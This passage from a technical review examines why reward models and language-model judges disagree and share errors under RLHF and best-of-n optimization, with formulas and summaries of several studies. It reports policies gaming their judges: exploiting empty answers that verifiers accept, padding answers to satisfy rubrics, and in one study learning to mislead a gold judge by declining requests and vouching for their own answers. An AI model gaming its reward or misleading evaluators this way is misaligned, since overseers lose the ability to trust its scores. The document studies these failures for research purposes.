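The same calculation applies to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r1/β), which raises the mean of r1 by (τ² + σ²)/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The KL distance for this shift is K = (τ² + σ²)/(2β²), so √(2K) replaces m_n. At K = 10, the overstatement is 3.2 and the gap is 1.6.

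The gap grows with n in points but stays the same as a share of the possible gain. At n = 16, the candidate model 2 scores highest would get 2.50 on model 2's scale, and optimizing for model 1 loses 0.62 of that. This is a normalized cross-model regret of 0.25, which is the same at every n. Harder selection increases the loss in points even though the two models' scores are no less correlated than before.

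Real reward models don't satisfy these assumptions. The example gives every response the same error variance and the same correlation between errors, however unusual the response is. In the example, true quality also keeps rising with n, so it can't explain overoptimization. Quality could fall if, for example, a few errors were far larger than a normal distribution would produce, or if errors grew as responses became less like the preference data.

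Afrin and Shihab prove a looser bound that holds for any distribution of quality. If the errors' tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², the expected overstatement is at most σ√(2 log n), leaving aside the constant for the prompt. For n = 16 and σ = 1, the bound is 2.35, nearly twice the figure in the example. In their simulations with normal scores, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. Aouad and colleagues found that a formula based on choosing among independent normal draws explained 97 to 99% of the variation in gold scores in their experiments. This supports the normal approximation for gains in quality but doesn't test whether the correlation between two proxies' errors is constant.

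### Equal accuracy, different favorites

A training method is underspecified if it reliably produces models that do well on held-out data like the training data but whose behavior on other data varies from run to run. Eisenstein and colleagues provided the original evidence that reward models have this problem. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

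Two of the tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's replies. In the third, the models judged whether a news summary was factually consistent with its article. Within each group of 25 models, the standard deviation of held-out accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

Each model then chose the best of n responses, and the other models scored its choice. These are the averages for the largest Reddit summarization models, where the score gap is the chooser's score minus the other model's:

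| n | Same choice, different pretraining seeds | Same choice, shared pretraining seed | Score gap, different pretraining seeds | Score gap, shared pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 86% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 40% | 57% | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 26% | 43% | 0.53 | 0.25 |

Across all model sizes on the two preference tasks, reward models from different pretraining seeds chose the same best-of-16 response only 39 to 45% of the time, compared with 55 to 70% for models that shared a pretraining seed. Larger models didn't agree more. At n = 64, the score gap between summarization models from different pretraining seeds was 0.28 for the smallest models and 0.53 for the largest.

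The falling rate of identical choices is weak evidence that disagreement grows, because a larger pool contains more responses that nearly tie for the top score. The score gap is better evidence, and it grew by a factor of 3.5 between n = 2 and n = 64, compared with 4.2 in the normal example. But the chooser's gain over a random response grew almost as fast, so the gap was about 24% of that gain at every n. For the two smaller sizes, this share rose slightly, from 17% to 20% and from 24% to 26%. Best-of-n selection up to n = 64 therefore mostly magnified a disagreement that already existed among ordinary responses.

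Reinforcement learning changes the responses that reward models score. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post from the policy every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak. It was also substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs with the same one.

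With five summaries each time, a growing pool can't explain this decline, but a narrowing range of quality might. A trained policy's responses often resemble one another, which leaves smaller differences in quality for the models to detect. In the normal example the correlation between the two models' scores is

(τ² + ρσ²)/(τ² + σ²) = 0.75

and reducing τ² from 1 to 0.2 lowers it to 0.58 without any change in the errors. The models would still favor different responses, but choosing the wrong one would cost less if they were all about equally good.

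Other results from the same study suggest that some errors do harm. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data scored the summarization policies. When the policy had trained against one of the smallest reward models, the larger model's average score rose from −0.97 at the strongest KL penalty to −0.40 at a moderate one, then fell to −1.78 at the weakest. When the policy had trained against one of the largest, the score kept rising as the penalty weakened, reaching 1.73. Optimizing harder against a small reward model therefore widened its disagreement with the larger model, until the larger model scored the policy below where it had started.

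Eisenstein and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset and optimized a policy for one of them. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The reward models were built on base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap was probably smaller than it would have been with different pretraining data.

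### Which errors a policy amplifies

The normal example spreads errors evenly over all responses, but a policy often amplifies one particular flaw. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw this would be. A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the flawed answer and the judge sometimes rewards it. They therefore calculated each flaw's exposure before training:

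exposure = N · p · f

Here N is the number of responses per training step (256 in their experiments), p is the share of the policy's responses that have the flaw, and f is the share of those flawed responses that the judge wrongly accepts. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems against seven judges and tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, such as bare punctuation or an unsupported claim to be correct. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

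The original policy produced only 19 such answers in about 175,000, so Lyu and colleagues added them to its fine-tuning data. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which available flaw spreads first, but it doesn't measure how often policies come upon these flaws without added examples.

This increases disagreement between judges even though the judges themselves don't change. Suppose 2% of a policy's answers have a certain flaw, and judge A accepts 60% of those while judge B accepts 10%. The judges disagree on at least half of the flawed answers, but that is only 1% of all answers, too few to matter much on a test set. The flaw's exposure is 3.1 under judge A and 0.5 under judge B, and no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 spread in the main runs. If training against judge A then makes all of the policy's answers flawed, the two judges will disagree on at least half of them.

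Better accuracy doesn't necessarily prevent exploitation. Lyu and colleagues compared a verifier with the model it was fine-tuned from. The verifier was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted two of the empty answers on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original model. When they trained the same starting policies on hard problems, the policies exploited the verifier in all three runs and the original model in one of three.

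In these experiments, all the exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each response with others to the same problem. When few of those are correct, a flawed answer that the judge accepts stands out, and it had about 2.6 times as much influence on training as it would on an easy problem. Judges can therefore start to disagree on hard problems even when tests on easy ones show nothing wrong.

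### Larger models, judges and rubrics

Later experiments have found the same divergence with current language-model judges. Most compare the judge used in training with a stronger one, rather than comparing two equally accurate reward models. Some of the disagreement they find therefore comes from the weaker judge's lower accuracy, but that doesn't explain why the disagreement grows during training.

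In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the reference judge's rating of one policy fell by about 300 points between steps 320 and 460, while the rating from the judge used in training rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions are comparable.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model checks which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. They trained policies on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the checker. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three models on a stronger panel rejected.

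With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The medical result was similar for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Part of the rise could have come from the policy running out of criteria it could genuinely meet. But the training reward kept climbing while the reward calculated from the panel's judgments leveled off, so the total disagreement also grew. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21% on medical questions and between 19 and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. An accurate enough checker can evidently prevent the growth over a training run of this length.

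Even with the better checker, another disagreement remained, between judging answers by the rubric and judging their overall quality. When the three panel models judged medical answers by the rubric, they preferred the trained policy to the starting policy on 86% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the starting policy on 78%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and the trained policy's answers had become more complete but also longer and less accurate. Optimization had caused the same models to reach different conclusions under the two standards, and checking the rubric more accurately would not fix that.

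Wang compared two judges, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. With thresholds set so that each accepted 80% of correct answers, the Llama judge initially accepted 28% of wrong answers and the OLMo judge 27%. After Wang trained a small policy against each judge, the Llama judge accepted 76% of its policy's wrong answers and the OLMo judge 89%. The OLMo judge also failed sooner, after about 25 steps compared with 44. Similar initial error rates can therefore lead to different results, although these figures don't directly measure disagreement because each judge was scored on its own policy's answers.

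Developers can also search for disagreement deliberately. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained one policy to answer a prompt and another to write an alternative that would make an ensemble's predictions vary as much as possible. On new prompts, the ensemble disagreed more about the trained policies' answers than about the reference policies' answers. The trained policies also produced more pairs on which the ensemble disagreed widely and its average prediction contradicted the synthetic judge that stood in for human preferences. This suggests that policies can produce responses with more disagreement, but because disagreement was the goal of the training, it is not evidence that ordinary optimization has the same effect.

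### When the disagreement shrinks

Further optimization can also reduce disagreement. Liu and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges, and the policies learned to mislead the gold judge too. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly, until they were also very high. The strongest policy earned these scores by declining users' requests and vouching for its own answers, a pattern that Liu and colleagues found consistently in 100 outputs they read. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, preferred that policy's creative writing to a standard Gemini model's about 90% of the time.

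Whether optimization made a judge disagree with the gold judge depended on how the judge had been trained. One judge with 4 billion parameters had trained on the gold judge's written reasoning, and another of the same size had trained only to match its scores. Their agreement with the gold judge on test data was almost the same, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Policies trained against the score-matching judge showed the usual divergence, earning high scores from it and low ones from the gold judge. The policy trained against the judge that had learned from the reasoning found an exploit that earned high scores from both that judge and the gold judge.

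Eisenstein and colleagues saw a simpler case in factual summarization, where all the reward models gave very short summaries high scores. Disagreement can also shrink because the policy has learned to give answers that any competent judge would recognize as good, and the scores look the same in both cases.

In the normal example, a shared exploit corresponds to a region where ρ is close to 1. If selection intensifies from n = 16 to n = 1,000 and the policy's responses move from a region where ρ is 0.5 to one where it is 0.95, the gap between the models falls from 0.62 to 0.11. Meanwhile, model 1's overstatement of quality rises from 1.25 to 2.29.

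## Errors that all the reward models share

The reward models in an ensemble disagree only when their errors differ. An error that raises every model's score by the same amount leaves the spread of scores unchanged, and a policy can exploit it as easily as it could exploit an error in a single model.

### The common part and the differing part

Afrin and Shihab put all the models' scores on a common scale and then split model j's score for response y to prompt x into three parts:

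r_j(x, y) = q(x, y) + b_j(x) + e_j(x, y)

Here q is the true quality, b_j is the model's arbitrary constant for the prompt, and e_j is an error that varies between responses and averages to zero across them.

In an ensemble of J models, the average error ē stays in the mean score. Each model's departure from that average, e_j − ē, produces disagreement. Suppose each model's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The sum of the errors then has J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances averaging ρσ², and dividing by J² gives

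Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If we measure disagreement as the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, with the prompt constants removed, its expected value is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The two quantities add up to σ², so for errors of a given size, any variance that doesn't show up as disagreement stays in the mean score.

A mean of N independent models would have an error variance of σ²/N. Setting this equal to Var(ē) gives the ensemble's effective size:

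J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

For five models with σ = 1, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.0 |

If the reward models' errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.6, five models are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. A hundred are equivalent to about 1.66, and the limit for any number of models is 1/ρ, or about 1.67.

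Someone who judged these ensembles by their disagreement would pick the last one, whose mean has more than three times the error variance of the first. But disagreement can also be low because the models' errors are small. Five models with independent errors of variance 0.05 would have the same expected disagreement of 0.04, and their mean would have an error variance of only 0.01.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

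No analysis of the scores alone, however clever, can distinguish these two cases. Afrin and Shihab's proof takes one line. Choose any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every model's error:

(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j = r_j

The scores are unchanged, and so is anything calculated from them, including the disagreement. But the true quality has changed, and the average error has gone from ē to ē − h. Since h can be almost anything, the response that the ensemble scores highest could be the best or the worst, given the same scores.

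Suppose five models each score an answer that omits a drug warning 1 point above an answer that includes it. All five are right if the answer without the warning is 1 point better, but all five have made the same 3-point error if it is 2 points worse. A sixth model that agreed with them would fit both possibilities equally well.

One way around this limit is to make assumptions about the errors. *CARE* (2026) models the scores of several judges as the result of hidden factors, which are true quality and influences that several judges share. It proves that, under its assumptions, the dominant pattern in the scores recovers quality without any labels. This is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's proof because the assumptions rule out most choices of h. But if every judge overrates long answers, the dominant pattern may be partly length, and the scores can't show whether it is. The alternative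 is to use an anchor, a quality signal from outside the ensemble, such as an exact checker or a human label.

### How much a search can exploit

Afrin and Shihab's bound on overstatement also covers best-of-n selection by an ensemble's mean score, if the tails of the average error are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. For any positive λ, exp(λ × the largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ × error) over all n responses, and each term in the sum has an expected value of at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking expectations and logarithms gives

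expected largest error ≤ (log n)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log n/v), where it equals √(2v log n). The chosen response's error can't exceed the largest error, so on average the mean score overstates that response's quality by at most √(2v log n), apart from the prompt constant.

For n = 16, moving from one model with v = 1 to five models with a correlation of 0.6 lowers the bound from 2.35 to 1.94. An unlimited number of such models would lower it only to 1.82. Because the bound depends on v log n, a developer who uses five models but raises n from 16 to 59 returns the bound to 2.35.

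The quality lost by not choosing the best response is at most the chosen response's error minus the best response's error, which gives a bound of 2√(2v log n), or 3.9 for the five models. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, even perfect selection among 16 responses gains only about 1.8, so the bound doesn't guarantee any gain here. The bound is also very loose, since the average loss never exceeded 12% of it in Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors.

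The bounds also hold when the system uses earlier scores to decide which responses to try next, as long as, given everything seen so far, the errors still average zero and have the same tails. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition by moving the policy toward responses that all the models overrate.

### Noisy anchors and misleading ones

A developer with an anchor can estimate each model's error by subtracting the anchor's value from the model's score, but most anchors are noisy. If the anchor's value is q + η, the measured error of model j is e_j − η, with the same η for every model. If this noise is independent of the models' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to the measured variance of the average error and leaves the disagreement unchanged. A real shared error would have the same effects. In the five-model example, an anchor with noise variance 0.5 would raise the measured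 variance from 0.68 to 1.18 and lower the measured effective size from 1.5 to 1.3.

A second anchor can correct the estimate. The developer measures the ensemble's average error against each anchor separately, then calculates the covariance between the two results:

Cov(ē − η1, ē − η2) = Var(ē) − Cov(ē, η1) − Cov(ē, η2) + Cov(η1, η2)

If the two noises are independent of each other and of the models' errors, the last three terms are zero, leaving the true variance. Afrin and Shihab checked this in a simulation where the true variance was 0.625. A single anchor with noise variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two anchors gave 0.623.

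The same formula can give a misleading estimate if the anchors are badly chosen. Suppose both anchors are reward models that share the ensemble's common error and have some independent noise. In the five-model example, the common error has variance 0.60 and cancels out of both measurements, so the developer would estimate a variance of 0.08 when the true figure is 0.68. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge.

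Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, and with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data. PaLM 2's evaluations showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's, which suggests that the larger model shared some of the smaller ones' errors.

### Audits of real reward models

In their first audit, Afrin and Shihab used an 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama as the anchor. The ensemble had four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. For each of 200 test prompts, the ensemble selected from 32 responses, and one of the DeBERTa models did the same on its own.

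| Policy | Reward models | Effective size | Overstatement | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen | 4 | 1.49 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Using an ensemble of four models instead of a single model reduced the overstatement in scores by 33% and 46%, but it reduced the quality lost in choices by only 10% and 16%. The comparison involves only one single model and one ensemble, so some of the improvement may have come from adding better models. The effective sizes are also uncertain, because noise in the anchor makes them too low and errors shared with the anchor make them too high.

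The second audit used school mathematics problems, where the anchor is the correct answer. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 combinations of five reward models on answers from a very weak policy, which was right 3% of the time. On 120 test problems with 32 answers each, the mean of all five models selected a correct answer 10% of the time, although 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other way of combining the scores did detectably better than the plain mean, and *CARE* selected a correct answer 9.2% of the time. So few answers were correct that the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

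Afrin and Shihab also compared two learned anchors, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. The estimated loss from the ensemble's choices on the open-ended prompts was 4.0 when measured with one anchor and 7.3 with the other. At least one anchor must therefore have been seriously wrong on these prompts, where developers most need a learned anchor because no exact checker exists.

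Even with exact answers, a guarantee takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a version of their bound that needs no assumption about the errors' tails and estimated it from 80 pairs of mathematics answers. In all 855 settings, the bound was no tighter than the largest error the scale allows. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. Reducing that allowance to a useful size would take about 100,000 pairs.

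### Exploits that a whole ensemble rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for specific shared errors. They trained policies against an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, and against each member alone, then tracked how the policies' outputs changed. In the preference data for assistant replies, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. Training against the ensemble raised the share to about 50% of the policy's replies, as did training against three of the five members individually.

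Policies trained to summarize Reddit posts wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied much more from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote very short summaries that also left out numbers, since a summary with fewer specific claims can contradict the article in fewer places. The reward models in each ensemble all gave higher scores to these changes, so averaging their scores did not prevent the changes.

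Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones in the preference data, so all five models could learn from it that longer is better. But few summaries in the data were as long as the trained policy's, so the data gave little evidence of the length at which this stops being true. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may err in the same direction. Collecting labels on overlong summaries would address this error directly, while a sixth model trained on the old data would probably repeat it.

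Ensembles helped more when their members had different pretraining seeds. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the evaluation model ranked the summary chosen by an average single reward model above the original policy's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed, and to 90% for one whose members had different seeds.

### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

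A shared error can do serious harm even when the judges are right about most answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. The study covers 814 training runs with various judges and other graders.

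At ordinary settings, the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the students learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only about 35% of the untrained student's answers. Most of Llama's answers were right, so any judge this strict had to reject more than half of the right ones. For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the threshold was a 98% probability that the answer was correct. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a probability of 96%.

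Llama's 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that it answered correctly. The judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before training, but only 1% of the present-day capitals. None of the 187 had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it still named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

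To test whether the twelve verdicts were the cause, they copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only those twelve by hand. With a grader otherwise about as lenient as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of the questions about the capitals of former states when the grader accepted all twelve, and 90% when it rejected them all. With a strict grader, rejecting just four of the twelve raised refusals from 31% to 85%.

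The standard measurements would not have revealed the problem, because the strict judges changed which kinds of question the students refused but not how many. Students trained with these judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for students whose grader rejected right answers at random and made them abstain equally often.

Yue and Vance then tried a majority vote of five judges from different developers: the Qwen judge, Mistral-Nemo, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Granite. The vote separated right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge. But when they made it equally strict, it rejected eleven of the twelve answers for one student and ten for the other. After training, Qwen refused 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused 95%. Random rejections that produced the same overall abstention as the single judges removed 19% and 50%,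 so strictness explains only part of the loss.

The vote failed because the judges rejected the same right answers. When one of the four judges rejected a right answer to this kind of factual question, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time. When that judge accepted a right answer, at least two of the others rejected it only 17 to 29% of the time. Disagreement among the judges would therefore have given little warning about most of the right answers that the vote rejected.

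A developer can check the judges without labels by having the untrained student answer each question many times and counting how often the judges reject its consistent answers for each kind of question. The judges rejected 75% of Llama's and Qwen's consistent answers about former states, but less than half of their consistent answers overall.

The students' own consistency also worked as a reward. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained student and rewarded the most common one if at least 20 samples agreed on it. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Students trained this way refused about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals. On average, their true reward was within 0.2 points of that of students trained with the answer key, on a 100-point scale. But the method also rewards mistakes that the student makes consistently, and finding a suitable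 cutoff requires some labeled answers. On one dataset, Qwen scored 3.4 points lower with the standard cutoff.

The study covers short factual answers and fairly small student models. Yue and Vance found a second lost category, questions about which country a place is in, but in a task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not concentrate on particular categories. Whether the same effect occurs in longer answers is still unknown.

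### Would more diverse models solve the problem?

These ensembles may not have been diverse enough. Eisenstein and colleagues' models shared an architecture and preference data, and the five judges in the capitals study were all fairly small. Diversity does help. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that strong models trained on weaker models' labels improved more when the strong and weak models had made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy.

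Models from different developers are much less certain to provide this diversity. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If models chose among the wrong answers at random, the figures would be 13% and 33%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of the excess may come from the questions rather than the models' training. Either way, an ensemble still makes the errors its models share.

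Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was about 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, and 2 points higher when the models came from the same company. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company or architecture mattered more than accuracy.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Let c be the average probability that two models choose the same option, and c0 the value expected if their mistakes were independent. The similarity is

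(c − c0)/(1 − c0)

The similarity measure is 0 when models' mistakes are independent and rises toward 1 as their mistakes coincide. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability. Using an unusual architecture did not seem to be enough to avoid this.

Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. An outside judge can therefore share errors with the policy as well as with the ensemble.

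In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested the diversity argument directly with nine judges from seven model families. On 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 and the panel had an effective size of 2.2. Its effective size was 2.0 on a standard set of preference pairs. Panels of human raters had effective sizes of 4.0 to 5.8 on the sentence questions and two related tasks, so the tasks themselves don't cause everyone to make the same mistakes.

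Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective size to 1.9, although seven judges with the average correlation would have had 2.1. In each of the three most strongly correlated pairs, the two judges came from different families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation at 0.60. When all nine judges agreed, their answer differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. People may have been narrowly divided on some of those questions, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective size was only 2.7.

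An effective size calculated from pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and every pair's errors are uncorrelated. If all three are independent, they are all wrong on 12.5% of questions. But they are all wrong on 25% if every question has either exactly one model wrong or all three, with the four possible patterns equally likely. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that, on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as their pairwise correlations implied.

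More diverse models can still help if their errors differ. Kohli calculates that halving the average correlation would raise the panel's effective size from 2.2 to 3.5. But different company names are weak evidence of different errors, and so are different architectures if the models learned from the same labels. If the raters overlooked a drug interaction, every model that fits their labels well will undervalue a warning about it. A reward model trained on pharmacists' labels is more likely to make different errors, even if it uses the same base model as the rest of the panel.

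## Whether disagreement falls on high-stakes questions

Suppose a developer finds that two reward models choose different answers for 12% of prompts. That figure could consist almost entirely of wedding toasts, or it could include a large share of the questions about drug interactions. To find out which, the developer can sort the prompts by how much a mistake would cost, before looking at any scores, and calculate

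concentration = flip rate among high-stakes prompts / flip rate among all prompts

Suppose 120 of 1,000 prompts flip, including 12 of the 50 high-stakes prompts. The flip rate is 24% for high-stakes prompts and 12% overall, so the concentration is 24/12, or 2. A value of 1 would mean that stakes make no difference, and a value below 1 would mean that the models agree more on high-stakes prompts.

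With only 50 high-stakes prompts, the 95% interval for the 24% flip rate runs from about 14% to 37%. The concentration could therefore be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.1, even if we treat the overall rate as exact. With 120 flips among 500 high-stakes prompts, the interval would shrink to between 20% and 28%.

The concentration ratio also cannot exceed 1 divided by the overall flip rate, because no group can flip more than 100% of the time. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen picked different top responses for 80% of the prompts, which caps the ratio at 1.25. For models that disagree this often, the pairwise flip rate can show a larger difference between groups.

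A concentration of 1 would not be reassuring. If a high-stakes flip costs 100 times as much as any other, the 12 flips in the example account for 92% of the total cost. With a concentration of 1 there would be 6 of them, and they would still account for 84%. What the ratio tells a developer is whether high-stakes questions are especially likely to get a different answer from a different reward model. When costs vary by degree, a weighted version avoids having to draw a line between high and low stakes:

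(Σ c_i f_i / Σ c_i) / (Σ f_i / N)

Here c_i is the severity of a mistake on prompt i, f_i is 1 if the choice flips and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of prompts. In the example, this gives 22% divided by 12%, or about 1.8.

### Close calls

Flips are most common when two responses are nearly tied, because a small difference between the models is then enough to reverse the order. If high-stakes prompts produce more near-ties, they will flip more often even if the models find them no harder to agree on. The figures in the example could break down like this:

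| | High-stakes prompts | Flips | Other prompts | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 25 | 11 (44%) | 175 | 77 (44%) |
| Clear | 25 | 1 (4%) | 775 | 31 (4%) |
| All | 50 | 12 (24%) | 950 | 108 (11%) |

Among close prompts, the flip rate is the same for high-stakes prompts as for the others, and the same is true among clear prompts. The concentration of 2 arises entirely because half of the high-stakes prompts are close, compared with 18% of the others.

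The developer should compare prompts with similar score margins, measured by the average gap across several other reward models or by the split in a human vote. If the margin came from the two models being compared, their disagreement would itself make it look small, because when they prefer different responses, their gaps have opposite signs and partly cancel in the average.

Large-margin flips, where each model scores its own choice well above the other model's choice, should be counted separately because near-ties can't explain them and they cause most of the cross-model regret.

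The unadjusted ratio is still worth reporting, because it makes no difference to the person asking whether the wrong answer outscored the right one by 0.01 or by 3 points.

### Topics that divide the raters

One decent reason to expect a concentration above 1 is that high-stakes topics may divide the raters more. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets that several people had labeled. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences.

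Most of the causes were harmless. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Safety played a part in 16% of those in MultiPref, and the choice between two ways of refusing in 20%, but neither appeared among the disagreements in HelpSteer2. These percentages are shares of the disagreements, so they don't show whether raters disagreed more often about safety than about other things. If safety questions also made up 16% of all the pairs in MultiPref, raters would be no more divided on them than on anything else, but the study doesn't give that figure.

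One reward model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict ratings from 1 to 5, scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed and 0.86 apart when most of them called it a tie. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average gap was 1.34, much closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties. If two reward models are trained on ratings from opposite sides of such a disagreement and so score different responses higher, the margins will probably be large.

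In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured how disagreement among experts varied by topic. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health prompts on eight 5-point scales. Their ratings differed more for responses about suicide (an average deviation of 0.598) than for responses about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (0.461), with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.26 for the difference. Responses about hallucinations had the highest average deviation, at 0.602.

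Disagreement averaged 0.52 over all responses. It was about 1.15 times that average for suicide and 1.06 times for the cases that the study classed as severe. The effect is real but small, and the prompts were all chosen for their risks.

Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement may not affect preferences. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 for how clearly they stated the limits of an AI, while another used marks from 3 to 5. Giving almost every response the same mark only adds a constant to the scores, which cancels when responses are compared. But in interviews, the psychiatrists also described different priorities, which could reverse a preference. One put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context.

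Reward models could also disagree more on questions that their training data barely covers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorts the content of preference datasets by type and finds that HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, consists mostly of factual material, while another dataset, Community Alignment, has relatively more on moral and personal matters. A reward model trained only on HH-RLHF therefore has to extrapolate more on moral questions. Preference datasets differ less on style. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared three and found that all of them favored longer answers and mostly encouraged the same traits to a similar degree, though one showed no preference for politeness. If this holds generally, models trained on different data should agree more about an answer's style than about what it should recommend.

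### Safety and moral judgment

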